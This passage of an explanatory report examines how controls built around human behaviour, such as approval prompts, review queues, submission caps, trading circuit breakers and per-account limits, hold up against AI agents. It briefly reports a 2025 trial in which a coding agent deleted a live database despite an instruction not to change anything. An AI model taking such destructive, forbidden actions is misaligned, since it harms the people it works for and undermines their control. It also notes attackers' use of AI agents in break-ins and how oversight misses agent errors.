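But a small audit will miss most individual mistakes. If 16 of the 1,600 daily actions are bad, a random 2% sample has about a 28% chance of including at least one on a given day, and about an 80% chance over a five-day week. The audit is good at finding recurring faults, which the company can then fix for the whole class of actions. To protect against a single disastrous action, the company has to rely on the limits it sets for the class.

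The paper predicts that at high volume, sampled audits will catch more bad actions than individual approvals do, but it hasn't tested this. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that individual approval gets worse with volume. But even a perfect auditor who reads 2% of actions catches only 2% of the bad ones, compared with the 5% that the tired testers caught. The auditor would have to read more than 5% of actions to do better.

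People may also be reluctant to decide in advance. Yan had a second group of participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to decide most actions individually. This group blocked 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% for the group that reviewed each action individually. Yan recruited some of the rule-setters later, without random assignment, and the reason they approved more is unclear from the study. A manager who answers for the result may be more willing to choose "allow" or "never" than someone trying out an agent at home.

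Software also has to recognize which actions belong to the approved class. When Yan used an AI model to sort tools by their descriptions, a "never" rule missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

### Is a sent email reversible?

Deleting the agent's copy of an email or sending a correction may not undo the harm, because the recipient may already have read, forwarded or acted on the message. If the agent quotes a customer $90 instead of $900, a correction doesn't restore the customer's trust. If the agent attaches the wrong file, the company can't make the recipient forget its contents.

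A company could hold each email its agent writes for ten minutes before sending it, so that it can still be cancelled. The delay only helps if someone or something checks the email during that time. The company could also let the agent draft emails freely but require approval to send them, or require approval only for emails to people other than colleagues.

Whether an action is reversible often depends on the system around it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a 2025 trial in which a coding agent deleted a live database despite an instruction not to change anything. The data could be recovered because a snapshot had been saved. Reading a confidential file changes nothing, but if the agent later repeats the contents to an outsider, nobody can undo the disclosure. Reversibility also depends on quantity. Lifting one mistaken block on a customer's account is easy, but a company that has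 blocked 50,000 customers on payday can't restore the access they lost that day, so the approved class of actions also needs a limit on how many the agent can take.

If an agent asked only about irreversible actions, people might have time to read the prompts. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using its models, Anthropic classed only 0.8% as irreversible, such as emailing a customer. At that rate, an agent taking 200 actions an hour would raise a prompt about every 37 minutes. But Claude did the classifying, one action at a time, and nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where developers can usually restore old versions of their work. A personal agent that spends the day writing to people and buying things would have to ask much more often.

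## What happens to review queues when submissions cost almost nothing to produce?

When a personal agent spends the day writing to people, somebody has to read what it sends. An approval prompt can protect the agent's owner, but not the employer, editor or claims clerk who receives the messages.

Reviewers have long relied on the effort of preparing a submission as an unwritten limit on how many they receive. That effort was also evidence that the sender was serious, since few people would spend an evening applying for a job they didn't want.

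Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* lists 50 kinds of message and request that AI has made easy to produce, including insurance claims, college essays and comments on proposed regulations. In one example, a cybersecurity firm cut the time to draft a sales email from 15 minutes to 45 seconds. At that speed, one person can draft 80 emails an hour instead of 4, but the people receiving them read no faster.

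### What a cover letter used to show

The best evidence on effort as a sign of seriousness comes from Freelancer.com, where employers post short projects and freelancers bid for them. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied about 5 million cover letters sent to over 100,000 web programming and internet marketing jobs on the site. In April 2023, the site gave members on its more expensive plans a button that wrote a cover letter tailored to the job post. Employers couldn't see who had used it.

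The researchers scored each letter on tailoring, or how closely its wording matched the job post. They compared freelancers who had the button with those who didn't, before and after it appeared. Access to the button raised the average tailoring score by 19%, and using it raised the score by about 161%. Freelancers sent over three-quarters of the AI-written letters within a minute of clicking.

The effect on callbacks, meaning private chats started by the employer, is less certain. Access raised the chance of a callback by about 5%, from a base of 7.4%, and use raised it by about 44%. The estimate for use was 51% in an earlier version of the paper, and that figure also appears in Narayanan's list. Cui and colleagues call these results suggestive because they depend heavily on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

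There is stronger evidence that the letters lost value as a signal. Before the button, a letter tailored one standard deviation better was associated with a callback chance about 0.5 percentage points higher. Afterward, that advantage fell by 52%, to about 0.24 points, and the advantage for job offers disappeared.

The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 70% among letters written with the AI button and by 36% among letters written without it. The drop was larger for the AI letters perhaps because employers recognized some of them. A freelancer who still spent an hour on a letter benefited less from it because the employer couldn't tell how long it had taken. The economist Judd Kessler, whom Narayanan quotes, says the tailored letter has become "a prerequisite rather than a differentiator".

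Employers turned to freelancers' records instead. The link between callbacks and a freelancer's reputation score, which is based on reviews of past work, grew 22% stronger. The shares of jobs that led to an interview, a hire and finished work didn't noticeably change, so employers seem to have coped. But Freelancer.com shows them a detailed work history for most applicants. People applying for a first job or to a college have much less to show, and Cui and colleagues warn that the loss of the letter could do more damage in those settings.

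The button also helped weaker writers, whom the old system had held back. Freelancers whose earlier letters were one standard deviation better than average gained less than half as much tailoring as the average freelancer, while weaker writers gained more than average. A programmer doesn't necessarily need to write elegantly, so some of what the old letters measured was probably irrelevant to the job.

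All of this concerns people using an AI tool, not autonomous agents, and a person still chose each job and clicked the button. It is also weak evidence about volume, because Freelancer.com limits how many bids each member can make. Free members get 6 a month, and paying members get 50 for $4.99 or 100 for $8.95. At a minute per letter, a member could use up 100 bids in under two hours. Cui and colleagues think the limits may explain why the number of applications didn't jump. Without them, more applications would have reached employers who had no more time to read them.

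### How a queue gets out of hand

For a simple queue, the average time from an item's arrival to a decision on it is

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where capacity is how many items the reviewers can handle per day and arrivals is how many come in per day. The answer is in days. The formula assumes that items arrive at random, that some take longer than others, and that reviewers work around the clock, taking items in order. With capacity for 100 items a day, it gives these times:

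| Arrivals per day | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 80 | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| 90 | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 95 | 4 hours 48 minutes |
| 99 | 1 day |
| 110 | No stable average; the backlog grows by 10 items a day |

Going from 80 arrivals to 99 adds 24% to the work but makes the average time 20 times as long. At 80, the reviewers have enough slack to clear the backlog after a busy morning, but at 99 they have so little that each backlog is still there when the next one forms.

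If reviewers can handle 100 items a day and 110 arrive, they never catch up. After a month they are 300 items behind, and a new item waits three days. After a year the backlog is 3,650 items and the wait is more than five weeks. A real queue usually stops growing eventually because senders give up or reviewers start to skim. Skimming lets reviewers handle more items, but they may miss the ones the review was supposed to catch.

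Small changes can also greatly shorten the time submissions spend in a queue that is close to its limit. With 99 arrivals a day, raising capacity from 100 to 110 a day cuts the average time from a day to about 2 hours 11 minutes. Removing 10 worthless arrivals a day has the same effect, if somebody can identify them without reading them.

### Two papers a month

arXiv is a website where researchers, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science, post papers before peer review. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. According to Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, about 300 volunteer moderators check that papers meet minimum standards. If they shared September's papers equally, each would have had about 135.

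On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each person to two new submissions per calendar month. According to a Mastodon post by theHigherGeometer (2026), the cap covers all subjects together and counts rejected papers, but not papers that a co-author submits. A separate limit of three active submissions at a time dates from 2024.

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains why arXiv capped submissions. Before AI, there was a "practical limit" to how fast anyone could produce separate papers, and moderators restricted the few people who were well above it. AI has made it unclear where that limit should be, so arXiv introduced the cap as a stopgap while it improves its tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI. This is a rare case of an organization openly adopting a written limit to replace one that the effort of producing papers used to impose.

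In a statement reported by Gault (2026), Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blamed a fairly small share of authors for sending so many low-quality papers that other people's papers can wait days or weeks. arXiv also complains of authors who split one study into several papers. Authors in at least some fields have a motive to do this. A commentator quoted by Grove, in *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, said that in computer science and AI, having a complete paper on arXiv can itself confer status.

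Avasthi (2026), a biologist who supports early sharing of research, objects that it seems odd to limit everyone if a small group is responsible. Avasthi also objects that the cap restricts a lab that finishes three papers after two years of work, a student posting thesis chapters, and anyone with a conference deadline. A paper mill, which produces papers for profit, can rotate the people who submit them. Authors also lose one of their two monthly slots if a moderator rejects a paper.

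Counting rejected papers makes sense for the queue, since a moderator has to read a bad paper to reject it. The rule about co-authors is harder to defend. The science blog telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would get around the cap by having different members submit. Ten people who write together can post 20 papers a month, while someone who works alone can post two. The cap therefore restricts solo authors most, though arXiv may have had solo authors using AI in mind.

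Avasthi complains more broadly that arXiv has tied the pace of published science to the time its volunteers can spare. Researchers who use AI well may get from one result to the next in days, and the cap makes them wait. Cutts is more sympathetic to slowing down, and compares the cap to a pen-pal app that delays every letter. Cutts thought harder about what to write because a quick follow-up was impossible. An author with only two slots may likewise save them for their two best papers, but this could also discourage people from sharing the failed experiments and early results that Avasthi thinks preprint servers exist to publish.

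The cap has not yet reduced total submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported a record 42,152 in October, 4.4% more than in September. But October is a day longer, and submissions per day rose only about 1%, from 1,345 to 1,360. Submissions had grown by nearly 3% a month on average over the previous two years, so the cap may have slowed growth slightly, but one month is far too short to tell.

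A cap on submissions per person can leave the total almost unchanged if few people exceed it. For example, if 9,800 authors send one paper each and 200 send ten each, a cap of two cuts the total from 11,800 to 10,200, or 14%. If each of those 200 recruits four colleagues to submit the other eight papers, the cap cuts nothing.

Nobody has published a count of how many of these papers came from autonomous agents. arXiv lets researchers use AI if they disclose it, so its totals include both papers that a model wrote almost alone and careful work by people who used AI tools. Avasthi, for instance, had Claude organize the blog post criticizing the cap, then argued with Claude and revised the draft.

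Cutts notes that OSF Preprints, another server, paused submissions indefinitely in August 2025. Under a policy announced in *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv's computer science section considers review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them. This saves arXiv's moderators time but shifts the initial review to journals and conferences, whose reviewers are often volunteers too.

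### When most of the reports are real

Open-source software projects publish their code and ask outsiders to report security flaws privately. A good report used to require skill, so maintainers could treat most reports as worth investigating.

AI made it easy to write a convincing report about a security flaw that doesn't exist. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, estimated in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's reports were AI-generated junk. Only about 5% had described a real vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four people, often for half an hour or more each, so the team was spending at least 30 hours for every real flaw. curl had paid rewards for valid reports since 2019 but stopped at the end of January 2026, partly to remove the incentive to submit junk.

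People were already using AI to find real bugs by then. In the autumn of 2025, Joshua Rogers, a security researcher, sent the curl project a long list of suspected problems he had found with AI tools, which led to about 50 fixes.

By the spring of 2026, even valid reports had become a burden. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, wrote that the team had gone from receiving two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day over about two years. Most of the new reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. Different people were also reporting the same bug, which had almost never happened before. Stenberg described a similar change at curl, where he was getting less junk but so many good reports that they took up hours of his day.

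A filter for worthless reports doesn't help much with this kind of queue, because somebody still has to confirm each flaw, fix it and release the fix. Waiting is also dangerous. If two honest researchers can find the same bug independently, an attacker with similar tools can probably find it too. A cap like arXiv's would be a bad idea here. If a researcher had found 20 real flaws and could report only two a month, the last two would stay unreported for nine months.

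Maintainers can ask reporters to include a proposed fix and a test that demonstrates the flaw. This moves some of the work back to the reporter, although AI can do much of it too. Maintainers can also merge duplicates automatically, but a project that receives ten times as many valid reports still needs more people or better tools for fixing bugs.

These accounts mostly describe people who ran AI tools and chose to send the results. They don't show how many reports came from agents working alone.

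### Who does each remedy keep out?

Any remedy that shortens a queue without adding capacity turns somebody away, and the five main ones fall on different people.

| Remedy | Which honest people it keeps out | How a determined sender gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per person | The most productive, and those who submit for a group | Uses more accounts or co-authors |
| Fee or deposit | Those short of money | Pays, if one success is worth enough |
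| Reputation | Newcomers | Borrows or buys an established account |
| AI triage | Those whose work looks unusual | Tries drafts on a similar AI until one passes |
| Random selection | Anyone unlucky | Sends more entries |

A deposit that the sender loses only on rejection is usually fairer than a flat fee. Let *V* be what acceptance is worth to the sender, *p* the chance of acceptance, and *D* the deposit. The average gain from submitting is

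*p* × *V* − (1 − *p*) × *D*

Suppose acceptance is worth *V* = $100 to an author, and each submission requires a deposit of *D* = $10 that is refunded on acceptance. A careful author with a 60% chance of acceptance gains $56 per submission on average, while someone submitting junk with a 2% chance loses an average of $7.80. A flat $10 fee would deter junk about equally well, but it would cost the careful author $10 per submission instead of an average of $4.

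The deposit stops working if the prize is large. With a $1,000 prize, the same junk earns $10.20 per attempt on average, and an agent can make thousands of attempts. The organization can then raise the deposit above about $20 or reduce the prize, as curl did when it stopped paying for reports. But $20 means little to a company and a lot to a student in a poor country, and authors can also lose their deposits because of reviewers' mistakes.

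Senders can also stake something other than money. This year, arXiv began threatening to suspend authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what an AI wrote, according to CERN Courier (2026). Such evidence includes references to papers that don't exist and leftover AI-generated notes to fill in the real numbers. Dietterich, quoted by 404 Media, argued that if authors didn't check the AI's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". The rule places no burden on careful authors, whatever their income. But because arXiv set the standard of proof high enough to protect innocent authors, the rule catches only careless ones, and an agent that checks its own references leaves no such evidence.

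Reputation requirements are hardest on newcomers. Until January 2026, first-time authors could post on arXiv if they had an email address from a recognized institution. They now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, as Library Learning Space (2026) reported. This makes the cap harder to evade, because someone who wants 50 new accounts would need 50 endorsements. But a researcher with no contacts in the field has to find a stranger willing to vouch for them. The shift toward reviews on Freelancer.com creates a similar problem, because newcomers need reviews to get work but have to work before they can get reviews.

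AI triage can make a large difference even with modest accuracy. If 30 of 110 daily arrivals are worthless and a filter removes them all, the reviewers are back to 80 arrivals and an average time of 1 hour 12 minutes. But if the filter also rejects 5% of the good ones, it turns away four honest people a day. Letting them appeal to a person is fair, but every appeal goes back into the queue, and an agent can write appeals as easily as submissions.

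The filter should test the work rather than guess whether an AI wrote it. Cui and colleagues describe current AI-writing detectors as error-prone, and arXiv permits AI-assisted papers. Avasthi suggests having software check whether the statistics can be recalculated from the data and whether the methods support the conclusions. Papers that come with data, code and a record of how the work was done would move through the queue faster. Honest researchers already have most of these records, but faking them for thousands of empty papers would be expensive.

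An agent that can write a paper may also be able to invent plausible data and a history to go with it, and a purely theoretical paper might have no data to attach. Still, machine checks are the only remedy here that could let arXiv accept more good papers instead of fewer. Avasthi argues that arXiv should have built better moderation tools instead of imposing the cap. But arXiv's volunteers would still have needed some relief while those tools were being built.

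Random selection favors people who submit more proposals. If a funder draws 100 winners from 1,000 proposals, each proposal has a 10% chance. Someone who enters 50 can expect five wins and is almost certain of at least one. To prevent this, the funder would have to allow only one entry per person, which brings back the problem of people using multiple accounts. Some funders, including the Swiss National Science Foundation, can draw lots among proposals that reviewers rate about equally. That avoids throwing away good proposals, but it doesn't shorten the queue because reviewers still have to read everything first.

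Sometimes an organization shouldn't try to reduce submissions. The effort of applying used to keep out people who wrote poorly, worked long hours or were too ill to fill in forms, and many of them had good claims. arXiv and an employer can choose what to accept, but an insurer or a tax office owes an answer to everyone with a valid claim. If AI doubles the number of valid tax refund claims, the extra claimants were already owed the money, and a cap or a fee would only keep it from them. The tax office would do better to pay refunds automatically when its records show that someone is owed one, which would also remove those claims from the queue.

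## How did stock markets reset their safeguards for automated trading?

After two failures of automated trading, the Flash Crash of May 2010 and Knight Capital's loss in August 2012, US stock markets had to improve the safeguards that work without human intervention. Regulators investigated both failures in detail, so we know a lot about which limits failed and what replaced them.

### Why nothing halted the Flash Crash

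A market-wide circuit breaker stops all stock trading when prices fall too far in a day. US exchanges created the first ones in 1988, after the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell 22.6% in one day. By 2010 the lowest trigger was a 10% fall in the Dow.

On May 6, 2010, prices had been sliding since the morning, partly because of worries about Greek government debt. The afternoon's events appear in CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the US futures and securities regulators, and in later investigations:

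1. At about 2:32 p.m., one trader began a large sale of E-minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index. By 2:45 the trader's program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion.
2. Buyers withdrew. By 2:45 the outstanding offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.
3. Stocks fell too. The Dow was down 3.9% at 2:42 and lost another 5.5% in the next five minutes, according to testimony by the SEC's chairman, Schapiro (2010).
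4. At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The price then began to recover.
5. Many stocks kept falling. Procter & Gamble reached its low at 2:47:15, 36% below its price at 2:40, and a few securities traded for one cent.
6. By 3:00 most of the sudden drop had reversed.

At its lowest, the Dow was about 9.2% below the previous day's close, just short of the 10% trigger. But a 10% fall wouldn't have halted trading either. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) explains that this trigger applied only until 2:30 p.m., after which only a 20% fall could stop the market. The rule let trading continue through smaller falls late in the day until the 4:00 p.m. close, and this one was over in about 20 minutes.

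The one-cent trades were possible because some firms had to quote a price at all times. When they didn't want to trade, they posted a placeholder, such as an offer to buy at a penny. A person would almost certainly have refused that price, but automatic orders to sell at the best available price were filled at it once the real buyers had gone.

### What did five seconds do?

Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which sell automatically if the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down to the next investor's level. The Chicago exchange's software paused trading if the latest price would set off a chain of these orders big enough to move the E-mini more than six points either way. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not trade (IFM, 2011).

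Trading programs can recalculate their orders many times in five seconds, which is too short for a person to phone a client. The E-mini rose from a low of 1,056 to 1,096 by 2:50 and 1,118 by 2:53. One recovery can't prove that the pause caused it, since the selling might have run out anyway, but the timing is consistent with that explanation, and the pause delayed trading by only five seconds.

However, it covered only one market. The New York Stock Exchange had its own mechanism for slowing trade in a volatile stock, but other exchanges kept trading normally. Some people told the CFTC and SEC that this made matters worse, because orders went to exchanges with fewer buyers instead of waiting. Others thought the slowdown had attracted buyers. The agencies did not decide which view was right.

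### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of US stock trading. On August 1, 2012, its software turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. That July, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held code Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned the old code on. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that stopped the old code once an order was filled. So when orders arrived with the switch on, the eighth server kept trading long after it had filled them.

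Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it didn't want. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute the fault ran. Several warnings and limits had failed:

- Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails about an error involving the old code. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
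- The account where the unwanted trades collected had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders.
- The main risk monitor relied on someone watching it. It gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.
- A cap on prices didn't apply to orders that Knight received before the opening, which included these 212.

Staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there too.

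At a steady pace, Knight's unwanted positions would have grown by about $2.5 million a second. An automatic $2 million limit would have tripped within the first second, and at the same rate of loss Knight would have lost around $140,000. This figure is rough because orders already sent would still have gone through. Harm grows with response time, and a person watching a screen could not have reacted within a second.

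Knight was already subject to a rule against this kind of failure. Its compliance department had concluded that the company met the rule, after a review that mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. The review didn't cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

### The new limits

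Rule 15c3-5, which Knight broke, dates from November 2010. It requires brokers to have automatic checks that block an order before it reaches the market if it looks like a mistake or a duplicate, or would exceed a preset financial limit. The limit applies to each customer's total orders and to the broker as a whole, so splitting a large order into thousands of small ones shouldn't get around it. These checks replaced reliance on staff to notice a bad order in time to stop it.

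Price bands replaced the assumption that somebody would look at a price before trading at it. The first version, in June 2010, paused trading in a large company's stock if its price moved 10% within five minutes (SEC). But that pause started only after the price had moved. Later rules prevent trades too far above or below a stock's average price over the previous five minutes (Kelley Drye's *SEC Approves SRO Proposals to Address Extraordinary Volatility in Individual Stocks*). The original bands were 5% for large companies and 10% for most others, and they doubled around the opening and close (WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*).

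If Procter & Gamble's average had been $60, for example, a 5% band would have allowed trades only between $57 and $63, preventing the sale at $39.37. The band moves with the average, so a price can still fall a long way if it falls slowly.

The third change was to the market-wide halts. The exchanges had already reset these several times, as MWCB Working Group describes.

| Year | First trigger | Length of the first halt |
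|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points on the Dow, then 12% | 1 hour |
| 1997 | 350 points, then 5.4% | 30 minutes |
| 1998 | 10% | Up to 1 hour |
| 2012 | 7%, measured on the S&P 500 | 15 minutes |

The early triggers for halting trading were fixed point drops in the Dow, so they unintentionally became stricter as the index rose. They first halted the market in October 1997, after a fall of 350 points. That was only 4.5%, and a fall of that size had happened on 11 earlier days since 1945. Within 24 minutes of trading resuming, the Dow fell far enough to close the market for the day. SEC staff concluded that the triggers were much too low. The exchanges switched to higher, percentage-based triggers in 1998, but found in 2010 that these were too high.

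The 2012 rules recalculate the triggers every day and keep the first two, at 7% and 13%, active until 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall at any time closes the market. On the day of the Flash Crash, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 traded as much as 8.5% below its previous close, so the 7% trigger would probably have halted the market. The old rules were designed for crashes slow enough that long halts early in the day would matter most.

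### Four halts in March 2020

The new triggers had their first real test when the pandemic reached the US. They halted trading on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020. On the first three days, the halt came within six minutes of the opening, and on March 16 it came after one second.

At each halt, trading stopped promptly in all of the more than 9,000 stocks and funds, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the halt's end. Prices became steadier afterward. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm.

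That conclusion is plausible but hard to verify, because nobody knows what prices would have done without the halts. The index still closed 5.2% to 12% down on those days. The group consisted of the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, with advisers from large trading firms, so its members were partly judging their own rules. The SEC made the rules permanent in its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022).

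The Chicago exchange still halted trading by hand. It learned of each stock market halt on a conference call and stopped its own trading about a minute later. Traders exchanged about 4,400 futures and options contracts during those delays.

There is less evidence about the other two reforms. Knight's case shows that Rule 15c3-5 doesn't help if a broker misjudges its own controls, but it can't show how many bad orders the rule has stopped elsewhere.

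### Does an approaching halt speed up selling?

If traders expect trading to halt when the market falls 7%, they may rush to sell when it is down 6% so that they aren't stuck with their shares. The rush could then cause the halt. This is called the magnet effect. In 2016 an advisory panel cited some evidence of it from China and recommended moving the US trigger back to 10%.

The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group found no sign in March 2020 of a magnet effect, in which prices fall faster as they approach a trigger for halting trading. The S&P 500 fell as much as 6.07% on March 11, short of the first trigger at 7%, and as much as 12.18% on March 16, short of the second at 13%. The one person who served on both bodies agreed that there was no longer a case for a 10% trigger.

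The index had fallen 6% on only five days since the price bands began, too few to show whether traders sell early as a trigger approaches. On four of those days, the fall reached 7%. On three of the four, futures had already hit their own limit overnight, so the market was likely to open sharply lower whatever the trigger was. That leaves two days on which traders could watch the trigger approach during normal trading. The market halted on one and recovered on the other. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% trigger, where the incentive to sell early would be strongest because trading stops for the day.

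An AI agent could have a similar reason to hurry if it knew that a service was about to reach a shared limit.

### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

A big advantage of a circuit breaker is that it responds to the price, so it doesn't need to identify which sellers are agents. A shop could likewise pause all refunds when the hourly total gets too high, without working out which customers are software. Knight's experience is also relevant to agents, since a limit that only a person enforces is of little use against a program making about 1,500 trades a second.

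But the SEC knew whom to investigate and fine because brokers have to register, whereas most websites don't know who operates the agents that visit them. Even so, adding up one trader's orders was hard in 2010 because the same trader could appear under different names at different brokers. The exchanges later built a shared record of trading, but the SEC is considering scrapping it in its current form and overseeing trading directly, according to Law360's *SEC's Atkins Floats Takeover Of Key Market Surveillance Tool*.

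Stock trading also happens at a limited number of venues, which can all stop together. Agents work across millions of websites, so an agent paused at one shop can go to another, much as orders may have left New York in 2010. Stock trading is also becoming less centralized. In September 2026 the SEC gave some crypto projects five years to support trading in tokenized stocks, digital versions of shares, without registering as exchanges or dealers (Law360's *SEC Issues Innovation Exemption For Tokenized Stock Trading*).

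Most services also lack an equivalent of the S&P 500, a single public number that shows within a second that something is wrong. A bank can count its own refunds, but no public index counts the false claims agents make across all banks.

Exchanges can also undo some of the damage. After the Flash Crash they canceled trades in securities whose prices had fallen 60% or more, and options exchanges canceled about 5,000 trades made after the halts of March 2020 had begun. Companies can't undo a sent email or the theft of a customer list, so a pause that starts after a 7% loss may be too late for that kind of harm.

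### AI agents at the broker

Regulators have begun to consider AI agents in trading, mostly by listing risks and asking questions. In December 2025, FINRA warned brokers that agents might act without human approval, exceed their users' authority, and take complicated steps that are hard to audit. Its report also advised firms using generative AI to keep logs, record the model version, and have people check for errors, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). In January 2026, FINRA asked firms how they were using agents and was still working on its guidance (InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026)).

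AI agents that trade have since become available to ordinary investors. In June 2026, Democrats on a House committee asked the SEC for its views on agents that trade for retail customers, citing concerns about investor protection and brokers' responsibilities (Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*). Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) links the request to AI trading tools that the broker Robinhood had introduced.

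Rule 15c3-5 covers customers who direct their own trading through a broker, so an agent's orders should have to pass the same checks as a person's. These checks would stop an agent that tried to spend far more than its owner had, but not one that misread a request and invested the owner's savings in the wrong company at the normal price. If thousands of agents running on the same model all decided to sell at once, each could stay within its own limit, leaving only the price bands and market-wide halts to limit the fall in prices.

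## Which assumptions about human behavior should be checked first?

Knight Capital's review mostly checked that existing controls worked as intended. A similar review today could approve a login lock even though many of the users logging in are no longer people. To catch this mismatch, an auditor has to find the assumption behind each control, and four questions help.

### Four questions about any threshold

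To find out where a threshold came from, the auditor looks for the email, support ticket or manual that first set it. A limit based on harm, such as the safe dose of a medicine, is right whoever places the order, but a limit based on human behavior, such as how fast people click, makes little sense once software does the clicking. If nobody knows where a threshold came from, the auditor should assume it was based on behavior.

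*Which population was the threshold fitted to?* Logs from before September 2026, when Muse and Dots launched, contain few personal agents. If the operator filtered out automated traffic before choosing the limit, it meant to exclude them entirely. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, points out a more basic assumption, that the person using an account is also the person making the request.

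The auditor should exceed the threshold in a test system to see what happens, because manuals and staff can be wrong. A single test would have shown Knight Capital that its $2 million limit didn't stop any orders.

*Who would notice if it failed?* A good answer includes a person, the alert that person would see, and how long the alert would take to arrive. "Customers would complain" is becoming a less reliable answer, because a person who can't check out may phone the shop, but an agent may buy from a competitor without its owner learning why. The auditor can look for this by counting accounts that hit a block and then buy nothing for a month.

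### Seven assumptions, most urgent first

Google named human speed as one of three outdated assumptions in its own access system. That assumption is hard to test directly, so it helps to break it into smaller ones and add a few unrelated to speed.

| Assumption about the user | A control that depends on it | How to test it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds few accounts | Order limit per account | Group a month's accounts by payment card, device and delivery address | Many accounts share a card, each just under the limit |
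| Finds effort costly | Refunds without investigation | Compare claims per 1,000 orders before and after agents became common | Claims rise but lost parcels don't |
| Is present to answer a question | Health questionnaire or approval prompt | Phone a sample of customers about their answers, or plant prompts that people should reject | Customers don't recognize their answers |
| Tires | Hourly limit on records opened | Add up each account's activity over 30 days | An account stays just under the limit day and night |
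| Fears punishment | Ban for breaking the rules | Follow banned users' cards and devices for a month | The same card returns under a new name within days |
| Does one thing at a time | Limit per session | Run ten test agents on one account at once | Every session passes but the total is far too high |
| Sleeps | Alert on activity at night | Record night alerts for two weeks without blocking anyone | Most alerts come from customers' agents |

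The order is a judgment about how much harm each failure can do and how long it can go unnoticed. For losses of money, a rough formula combines the two:

loss before discovery = loss per day × days until somebody notices

Suppose a faulty lock turns away 200 customers a day who would each have spent $30. If they complain and staff fix the lock within a day, the total loss is about $6,000. A leak of $500 a day in refunds that first shows up in the annual accounts will have cost $182,500, about thirty times as much. Some harms, such as a dangerous combination of medicines, can't sensibly be priced and should go to the top of the list anyway.

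Assumptions about the number of accounts should be checked first, because every per-account limit depends on them and each account can look normal by itself. Assumptions about effort come second, because there is often no written limit to check. Whether anyone notices when an effort assumption fails depends on who receives the extra work. Loosemore reports that objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform for filing them. The staff who answered them presumably noticed at once, but a similar increase could go unnoticed for months in a system that pays small refunds automatically. Loosemore also notes that the published cases of this kind involve people using AI, not agents acting alone.

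The assumption that users fear punishment is harder to check because an agent's principal may still fear it. A ban deters a customer with ten years of order history much more than someone who can open another account in a minute, so this assumption partly depends on the first.

Attackers' AI agents have already broken the assumptions that people tire and do one thing at a time. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes attackers using AI agents to automate stages of a break-in. By November, CISA had responded to numerous such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure, though it doesn't give a count. The attackers used familiar techniques, but they targeted more organizations and tried more varied ways in.

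CISA advises defenders to watch for high-volume bursts of activity, which should catch attackers who act quickly. The 30-day totals in the table are meant to catch attackers who spread their activity over weeks.

The assumption about sleep comes last because its failures are usually easy to notice, since they cause false alarms at night. It becomes more serious if the defenders are asleep. An auditor can stage a harmless incident at 3 a.m. and time the response. CISA recommends rehearsing incidents and naming people who may carry out containment steps that the organization has already approved and tested.

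### Auditing an online pharmacy

In an invented example, an online pharmacy has 60,000 customer accounts. Last month its support staff logged 240 complaints about the login lock and none about its other three controls, so the manager expects the auditor to spend most of the time on the lock.

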